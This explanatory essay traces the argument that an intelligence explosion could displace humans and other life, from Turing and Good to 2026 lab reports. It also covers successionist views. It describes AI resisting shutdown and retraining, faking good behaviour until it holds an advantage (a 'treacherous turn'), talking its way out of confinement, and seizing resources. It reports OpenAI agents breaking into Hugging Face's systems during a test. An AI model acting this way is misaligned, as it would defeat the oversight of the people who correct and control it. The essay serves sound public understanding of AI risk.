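# The risk that an intelligence explosion displaces biological life, and the case for AI developers not to trigger one

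## What an intelligence explosion is, and the argument against triggering one

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) accelerates progress in AI so much that years of advances take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea remained a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier developers, or AI labs) were openly trying to automate their own research. That year, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues, urged governments to start preparing. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

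They judge that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also, at the extreme, lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Some people conclude from that danger that developers should not trigger one, at least for now. The argument is hard to follow without some idea of what AI research consists of.

### What AI researchers do all day

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train one in two broad stages. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. During reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving an equation, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful approaches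 more likely. Reinforcement learning produced "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits them with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. Both stages need a lot of computing power, or compute, with thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. A single training run can last three months or more.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed", and large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. Engineers don't write out how the finished model will behave, so researchers spend much of the day trying things. For example, a researcher with an idea for a better mix of training data tries it on a small model, writes the code to try it on a bigger one, builds a test to see whether it helped, finds out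 why the run crashed overnight, and then persuades colleagues to put the change into the next main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole research loop.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists over sixty AI research tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training and the hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. "AI doing AI research" means software agents doing these tasks. The list comes from human workflows, though, so it may fit machines badly. AI agents might not need to write each other summary memos, for example, and Epoch AI allows that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like current AI research.

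### Self-improvement by degrees

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. Some early writers had in mind a program rewriting its own code. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this "hard" self-improvement, in which the system changes its own architecture but keeps its memories and goals. In "easy" self-improvement, AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs.

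AI labs are working on the easy kind of recursive improvement, which would be enough for an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as something that a system of agents, people, automated tests and data centres can do together. Improvement is recursive when the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself prove that this is happening.

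In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more loosely still, to cover everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops whose gains soon fade. This breadth is useful because laboratories move along the range gradually. Epoch AI grades each research task from 0 to 5. At 1, AI is useful for looking things up; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves; at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

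*When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic in June 2026, gives much the same history of the company. Engineers first pasted in snippets from a chatbot, then let agents edit whole files, then let agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Favaro and Clark compare this progression to a career. A new engineer is asked to "fix the export button", a more experienced one is asked to "find out why the network slows down under load", and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. They write that Anthropic's model Claude could do the first two kinds of work but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

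OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Full recursive self-improvement goes much further, with a system designing and training its successor without needing a human. Clark gives that a better than 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

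This loop could lead to an explosion, but it can also run for a long time without causing one. Although Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion. They think the newest systems are probably getting close. Epoch AI adds that an explosion could begin well before full automation. Definitions of an explosion vary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as exponential growth in capabilities. That is a low bar, because the length of software tasks that AI can finish is already growing exponentially, doubling about every four months. Defining it as years of progress squeezed into months is better, because that requires the pace of progress to increase.

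### Software and hardware

AI could speed up its own progress by improving hardware, first by designing better chips and eventually by automating the factories that make them. It could also improve software, which here includes algorithms, data, code and the way research is organised. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from software improvements alone, without more or better chips.

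The software loop turns faster because developers can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip design becomes useful only after years of manufacturing and construction. Ord calls the time that one turn takes the generation time. It is short for software, but a three-month training run still adds three months. Developers can avoid some of that delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but nobody knows how far this approach can go.

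Software gains also let more copies of a model work on AI research. If a new technique halves the compute needed to run the model, the same data centre can run twice as many copies.

Chan and colleagues estimate that at OpenAI alone, such a workforce could be equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way.

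That figure assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models, which it may not. The 20 million researchers would still have to share the chips on which they test their ideas. Ord also argues that models in which only efficiency grows describe a "labour explosion", with more workers but no smarter ones, so they probably understate what a system that also became more intelligent could do. Whether this labour would outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas depends on a number that economists call the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation.

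A software-driven explosion would also be harder for outsiders to notice than one that requires new chip factories. It could happen in existing buildings, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of it could happen before any outsider knew, because labs use new systems internally before releasing them. Hardware gains could still come later and prolong the acceleration.

### The argument in six steps

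The case against triggering an explosion comes down to five factual claims and a recommendation. People get off at different points.

1. AI systems can take over AI research. Those who disagree say that choosing the right problems is the part that matters, and that more training may never teach it; Anthropic sets out this objection and thinks it probably wrong.
2. Once AI systems have taken over, the loop speeds up rather than dying out. Many AI researchers reject the whole notion of an intelligence explosion, as *AI Researchers' Views* acknowledges.
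3. The systems that result surpass humans generally. Chan and colleagues leave room for doubt here, since AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it did so across the board.
4. Nobody can yet reliably set such a system's aims, or verify them. Hardly anyone at the labs denies this outright, but optimists expect automated research to solve the problem along the way.
5. Systems with the wrong aims would take over what humans and other living things depend on. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* holds out the hope that machines would find their own niche and leave the Earth alone.
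6. So developers should not start the process until someone can reliably set and verify those aims. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced, wants self-improvement opened up to everyone and not slowed down.

There are also people who accept all five factual claims and would welcome the machines as successors.

The argument doesn't require certainty about every claim. If each of the five factual claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about a third. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that two people who disagree only moderately about each claim can reach very different overall probabilities, and that a sceptic needs more than one plausible doubt to dismiss the worry, given what is at stake.

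Superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) would be dangerous even if it arrived slowly, if nobody had been able to check its aims. The argument therefore depends less on the claim about acceleration than it seems to. But an explosion would take away the time to address the danger, and Ord lists several ways this could happen. Capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research, company deliberation or public understanding. Each new model would be a bigger jump, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harms that moderately powerful systems cause. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system built after it. A lead of a few months over a rival could also become decisive.

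The recommendation depends on the claim about aims, because "until" refers to it. Getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity want, including in situations unlike its training, is called alignment. Pachocki thinks that those unfamiliar situations are the hard part. Developers can reward good behaviour in the situations that training covers, but smarter systems end up in situations that it didn't cover, and there is no satisfactory theory of what they will do there. OpenAI disclosed a small example in July 2026. Its agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, but they broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They kept to a rule against manipulating humans but ignored the broader point of what OpenAI had taught them, which was to stay within the task.

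Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. These admissions deserve some weight because they come from a company that is working towards it. But they stop short of recommending that developers not trigger an intelligence explosion. Pachocki wants a mixture of steering the process and coordinated slowdowns, and sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly. Anthropic worries that a lab that paused alone would mostly change who was in front. The recommendation therefore also depends on the premise that holding back would reduce the danger, which a person can reject while accepting everything about the danger itself.

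### Forms of displacement

"Displacement of biological life" means that machines take over the decisions and resources on which humans and other living things depend. Humans could go extinct, or they could survive without any real say in what happens. Other species and ecosystems could also be lost, whether or not humans are. Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish these outcomes. In an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Quickly, There's No Time*, an OpenAI employee said that some people use talk of humanity losing control as a euphemism for total extinction, while others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

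People could be marginalised without violence. Companies, armies and governments could hand over one decision after another because machines made them better or faster, until people could no longer take any of them back. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had something like this in mind when he rejected a "handover" of society to AI in a 2026 post, reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mowshowitz distinguishes three events: the point of no return, after which human decisions stop mattering in practice; the moment when AIs are visibly in charge; and the death of everyone. The point of no return is the deadline for a developer deciding whether to go ahead, and it could pass without anyone noticing.

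The usual reason for expecting smarter machines to displace people is that people displaced other animals. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* argues that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so a more capable AI could do the same to humans. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, published by CASSE, which campaigns against endless economic growth, reports that humans and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the mass of all mammals on Earth. Most wild mammal species survive within the remaining 5 per cent, and cattle and pigs are numerous but have no control over their lives, so the fate of both groups is closer to marginalisation than to extinction.

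The analogy is imperfect because other animals did not build humans and had no chance to shape what humans would want. AI developers do have that chance with AI, and much of the risk depends on whether they can use it.

Forests and oceans would recover from a nuclear war or a pandemic that ended civilisation, but they might not recover from an AI takeover, because the machines would still be there. The machines would need energy and materials, and plants, animals and microbes depend on the same sunlight and the same planet. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer written for a general audience, concludes that a superintelligence which took control and cared only about something alien would leave no room for biological life. It says this could be avoided if nobody builds such a system, if people align it, control it or stop it partway, or if it turns out to care about humans just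 a little. Even a little care might protect other species too, because one planet is a small share of what such a system could eventually reach, and surviving humans could look after some of the rest of nature.

The Scientific American essay offers a more hopeful precedent. Bacteria did not vanish when plants and animals evolved; some carried on much as before, and others came to live in animals' guts. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so they might leave to mine the outer planets. But animals need bacteria to survive, and machines that didn't need oxygen or food would have no similar reason to preserve the biosphere. Its survival would depend on the machines having aims that led them to leave the Earth alone, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

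## 1951 to 2014: how the argument was built

Before any computer could play a full game of chess, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was worried that machines would take control. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, he suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing took the idea from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear of what they would become.

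Turing gave radio listeners a gentler version the same year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He also compared the danger to that of pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which people don't worry about because pigs and rats have not become noticeably more intelligent.

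Turing's 1951 lecture already reaches the conclusion of the modern argument but gives hardly any mechanism for it. His machines surpass humans because they last a long time and learn from each other, and they don't design their successors.

### Good's machine and its proviso

I. J. Good, Turing's chief statistician at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, supplied the mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this would lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", a task now called the alignment problem.

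Good (1962) also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

The best-known version of the argument is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us" how to control it.

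People who quote this passage tend to leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, as the documentary filmmaker Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good was recommending that the machine be built. He also assumed that people would not know how to control it until it told them how. This is an odd safeguard, because anyone relying on the machine's instructions would already have to trust it. Today's hope that automated researchers will solve alignment along the way has the same problem.

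His forecasts were uneven. He thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the budget might be enough to build an ultraintelligent one, and he gave little reason for thinking the gap was so small. But he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", when many of his contemporaries expected hand-written programs to succeed.

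Good later came to doubt that this was desirable. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, to accompany a computing award. According to Barrat, who got a copy from Good's long-time assistant, Good now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He wrote that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". He was 82 and gave no argument in these few lines, so they tell us more about his views than about AI. He still accepted the mechanism he had described, but no longer hoped that people would be able to choose the outcome.

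### Vinge and the end of the human era

By then Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made the point about competition at length. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

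Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people must throw away their existing models of the world. He credited the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had applied it to technological change in general, but Vinge tied it to superhuman minds. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and one at a frontier company told them that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", because it is like an event horizon that nobody can see past.

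Vinge expected such a sharp break because machines could solve problems much faster than humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran those experiments faster still would be roughly as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Good had written as if the machine would be a tool. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

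He then went through the obvious precautions and rejected each of them.

- **Confinement.** Suppose a captive mind thinks a million times faster than its jailers. Five years of its thinking would take under three minutes of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that a captive with years to spare would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.
- **Built-in rules.** Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, so competitors would prefer the version without them.
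- **Prohibition.** Automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Vinge thought this would be true even if every government in the world were in "deadly fear" of the outcome.

Vinge's claim about prohibition remains a standard objection to holding back, though it is the weakest of the three as he left it. He offered no historical cases, and governments in deadly fear can do much more than pass laws. He also softened the claim a few paragraphs later, writing that small things can trigger an avalanche and that people set the initial conditions. He favoured putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence with computers and networks.

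In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machine descendants. Vinge counted the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result of an intelligence explosion, and perhaps not the scariest. He also described how the explosion might never start. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the computers of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

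### Chalmers puts the argument into premises

"Unquestionably" is a strong word, and in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) the philosopher David Chalmers worked out what would have to be true to justify it. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

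1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers allowed for a longer timeline than Good or Vinge did, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He used "defeater" to mean anything that stops systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

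He supported premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a physical system that engineers could in principle emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate engineering ought to be able to as well. Premise 2 depends on how the first AI comes about. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot extend that method to produce a much more intelligent child. If developers reach AI by a method they can extend, for example with better algorithms or more compute, extending it should take them past the human level.

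Premise 3 matters most, because it takes the argument from "somewhat smarter than us" to "incomprehensibly smarter". Chalmers imagined a series of systems, each creating a more intelligent one. For intelligence to keep rising, he needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each system builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, setting aside what "10 per cent more intelligent" means, the gains compound to more than a hundredfold after fifty generations. If instead each gain makes possible only half as large a gain in the next generation (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, even over infinitely many generations. Every system is more intelligent than its predecessor in both cases, but only the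 first case leads to an explosion.

The thesis can also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if a system can get better at almost everything except building AI. Good's definition makes the second possibility easy to miss, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must by definition surpass them at design. But the definition doesn't imply that the machine's successor will surpass it by a comparable amount.

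Chalmers also attached "soon after" to the premises, but proportionality alone doesn't determine how long each step takes. Ray Solomonoff tried to capture the timing in equations he published in 1985, as did Moravec later. Even if premise 3 failed completely, premise 2 would still imply that people share the planet with systems more intelligent than anyone alive.

The argument does not depend on whether machines could be conscious. As Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) observed, a chess program pursues its aims effectively without being conscious, and a machine could reshape the world in the same way.

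Chalmers came to think that if an intelligence explosion never happened, the most likely reason would be that people, or the machines themselves, chose not to bring one about, not that they were unable to. Vinge had considered much the same premises and thought that choice was hardly available.

### Intelligence without good intentions

The argument so far allows for a good outcome, because wisdom and kindness might increase along with intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the standard reason for doubting that they would.

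Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His orthogonality thesis is that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence's final goal could be to cure disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

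Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. A system can have all of that skill and use it to count sand, which was his answer to the objection that something so intelligent would realise that counting sand is pointless. He drew on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not need Hume to be right. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be a superb planner without ever acquiring that understanding.

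The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays, and would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a twinge on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning his life so that his pain falls on Tuesdays.

People on both sides often treat the thesis as stronger than it is. It concerns what is possible, and Bostrom noted in the same paper that it does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build. Nor does it give a probability that a real developer will produce a superintelligence whose goal is to count grains of sand. But it removes one reason to relax, because developers can't assume that an intelligent system will have good aims.

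Bostrom also claimed, more boldly, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This claim has held up less well, because nobody writes a goal into a modern language model as a line of code, and models trained on human writing learn much of what humans care about. But they may not reliably act on it in unfamiliar situations.

### From digits of pi to land and sunlight

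A machine might be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless, such as counting sand. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special care, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once it is switched off, so by its own standards a shutdown is a very bad outcome. More computing power would improve its chess, and money would buy computing power. Copies in several places would protect it against the loss of any one machine. If someone changed its goal to draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and noted that they help with almost any goal.

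Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims included surviving, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue an aim without feeling one, as most people do when they fill in a tax return.

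Another of Bostrom's examples of a simple goal is calculating the digits of pi. Suppose a very capable system's only goal is to calculate as many digits as it can. More digits take more computation, so the system has a reason to get more chips, and chips need electricity. Solar panels produce perhaps 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and weather, so a one-gigawatt supply takes about 25 square kilometres of panels. If the system keeps doubling its supply, the panels need more than all the land on Earth by the twenty-third doubling. They would compete with farms and forests for land and sunlight long before that. The machinery also needs metal, silicon and cooling water, and anyone who objects and can switch the system off is a threat to its goal.

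The system in this example displaces the forest because it has a use for the land and none for the forest, not because it hates anybody. This step in the argument links faster progress to the displacement of biological life, not only of human beings.

This conclusion depends on a few assumptions. The goal has to be open-ended, because a system whose goal was to produce a thousand digits would finish almost instantly and could stop. Bostrom later argued that even a limited goal might not be safe, since a system that could never be completely certain it had finished might keep gathering resources to check. The system also has to be capable enough to take what its goal requires, and that goal has to outweigh all its others. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog, highlighted this last assumption, noting that Bostrom's defence of orthogonality appeals to final goals that are both stable and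 overwhelming. Humans mostly don't have goals like that, and a trained network may not either.

Goal preservation may be the most awkward item on Bostrom's list for developers, because they fix mistakes by retraining. A system that cared about its present goals would have a reason to avoid retraining, or to behave well until it was over. Bostrom considered preserving goals in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself, so losing one copy need not matter much if another carries on with the same goal. Bostrom also gave several exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust.

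Omohundro thought that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was hopeless. He said they would treat every barrier as another problem to solve, so designers should accept self-improvement and concentrate on getting the goals right. This is an argument against trying to restrain a powerful system that already exists, and it has no force against a developer who declines to build one.

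### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) to test how much the claim about "almost any goal" establishes. He imagined a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and worked out which choices this makes more likely.

If the agent faces a single choice, random desires give no reason to expect one option over another, because for every set of desires that favours grabbing resources, another favours leaving them alone. Over a series of choices, Gallow found some biases. The agent tends to leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires, and to prefer options that give it more choices later. But he found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including survival and acquiring resources. He concluded that his results lend at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence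 would probably end in catastrophe.

The best reply starts from the bias towards keeping choices open, which Gallow accepts. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent pick from nine others later, an agent that ranks all ten at random has a nine in ten chance of finding its favourite among the nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. An agent must exist to make further choices, and it has many more of them if it has plenty of energy and material. The bias that Gallow accepts therefore also favours survival and acquiring resources.

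I don't think this establishes everything Bostrom wanted to show, because the nine-in-ten figure depends entirely on how someone counts outcomes, and an agent can often keep its options open without harming anyone.

An AI system's desires are not drawn at random, either. Developers train systems to finish long, difficult tasks, which could reward persistence and resourcefulness, but they also train them to defer to people, which pushes the other way. Gallow's objection therefore defeats the claim that almost any goal leads to disaster, but it leaves a tendency that training could strengthen or weaken. Only evidence about real systems can show which of these training does.

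### Decisive strategic advantage

An AI may have a reason to take resources without being able to take them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might beat humanity but can't be confident of it. The threat depends on how the AI's prospects from conflict compare with its prospects from cooperation. Suppose taking over is worth 100 to the system, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and a peaceful bargain is worth 40. Then conflict is the better option only if the chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If the chance is 99 per cent, hardly any bargain people could offer would be better than conflict.

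Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how a system could come to be that confident. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarized the book's conclusion as being "damn careful" about what kind of intelligent machines people build.

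The speed of an explosion matters most for whether one project can get far ahead of its competitors. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. If going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades, a project with a lead of a few months will have competitors at every stage. If it takes days or weeks, the leader could finish before the runner-up has properly started, and then use its superintelligence to stop anyone from catching up.

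The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom considered why a human government might hold back. It might be unsure of success, its officials might disagree or refuse orders, and most people don't value controlling two planets twice as much as controlling one. A single AI system with an open-ended goal could lack all these restraints.

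He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system could behave well for years and change course only once it had an advantage that nobody could reverse. While it is too weak to win, such a system has good reason to cooperate, whatever its aims, because cooperation keeps people from shutting it down. Good behaviour during testing is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour later.

Several steps in the argument for a decisive advantage can be disputed. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that improvements would spread among many competitors, with no single project pulling far ahead. Safety testing, theft of model weights and shared research could all narrow a lead. But AI could displace people without any one system gaining a decisive advantage. Several systems could divide the world among themselves and leave little of it to people, or people could gradually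 hand decisions over to AI.

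## 1988 to 2026: those who would accept machines as successors to biological life

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected much the same future as Vinge, and looked forward to it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a "postbiological" world in which machines would replace the human race. He denied that this meant oblivion, since the machines would be humanity's "own artificial progeny". In passages that organism.earth reproduces, he argued that both genes and culture shape people. Culture changes much faster than genes, but it has always needed living people to carry it on. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human DNA would be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

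According to Elon University's archive of old predictions, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a review.

Critics and journalists now call this view successionism. Its supporters often treat three claims as one: that machines will inevitably replace humanity, that letting them do so is permissible, and that it would be good. A person can believe one of these and reject the others. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, guessed in a 2023 lecture that machines would take over but said he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

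### From artilects to worthy successors

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis asked in 1989 who or what would be the dominant species on Earth, and called for a world conference on the question in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989). By 2008 he was directing an artificial-brain project in China. In *The Artilect War*, he calls godlike machines "artilects", the people who want to build them Cosmists, and the people who want to stop them Terrans. His Cosmists find human concerns petty in a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and they treat building artilects as something like a religion. De Garis admitted to being torn, awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war he expected people to fight over them.

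According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. Philosophers had used the word for people who discount an animal's suffering because the animal belongs to another species. The account is second-hand and includes little of Page's reasoning.

Richard Sutton is the most eminent researcher to defend succession openly. He helped found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. He later told David A. Price, who wrote about the "cheerful apocalyptics" for the Wall Street Journal, that AIs are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned off a misbehaving child. Slashdot's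 *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the exchange, in which Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity and Sutton answered that nothing was "sacred about human DNA".

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has tried to say which machines would deserve to take over. Moravec (1993) had already used the phrase "worthy successor" in *The Age of Robots*, but Faggella has built a podcast and a series of events around it. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines it as a being that surpasses the whole human race in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "(subsequently)" in moral value. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and asks why people shouldn't let machines carry the flame if they could take it further.

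The evidence about how many people agree is mostly anecdotal. About 100 guests attended Faggella's San Francisco symposium in 2025, according to a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at another symposium in New York that September. One researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that humans needn't survive, because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human writing. But Faggella told a dissenting speaker in New York that the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that people who accept machine successors are a small minority. De Garis usually asked his audiences to vote on building artilects despite the risk of extinction, and they split roughly evenly. But people who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a random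 sample, and none of this supports an estimate for AI researchers in general.

A milder attitude may be more widespread. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't want this but thought it better than everyone dying, and Teslo found many people in San Francisco who regarded it as one of the better outcomes. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports a new word for the idea that humanity will, or should, voluntarily hand over control. The prediction that humanity will do this and the claim that it should need separate arguments.

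### Is replacement inevitable?

Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no government or common outlook that could hold everyone back, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

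Greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater power. The most intelligent people do not run the world, although a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees might matter more than the gaps among humans. The lack of a common outlook makes prevention hard, but not necessarily impossible. Governments that agreed about little else phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, though those gases had affordable substitutes and superintelligence may not. Even if succession were certain to happen "eventually", that could mean within ten thousand years, which would be no reason to begin it this year.

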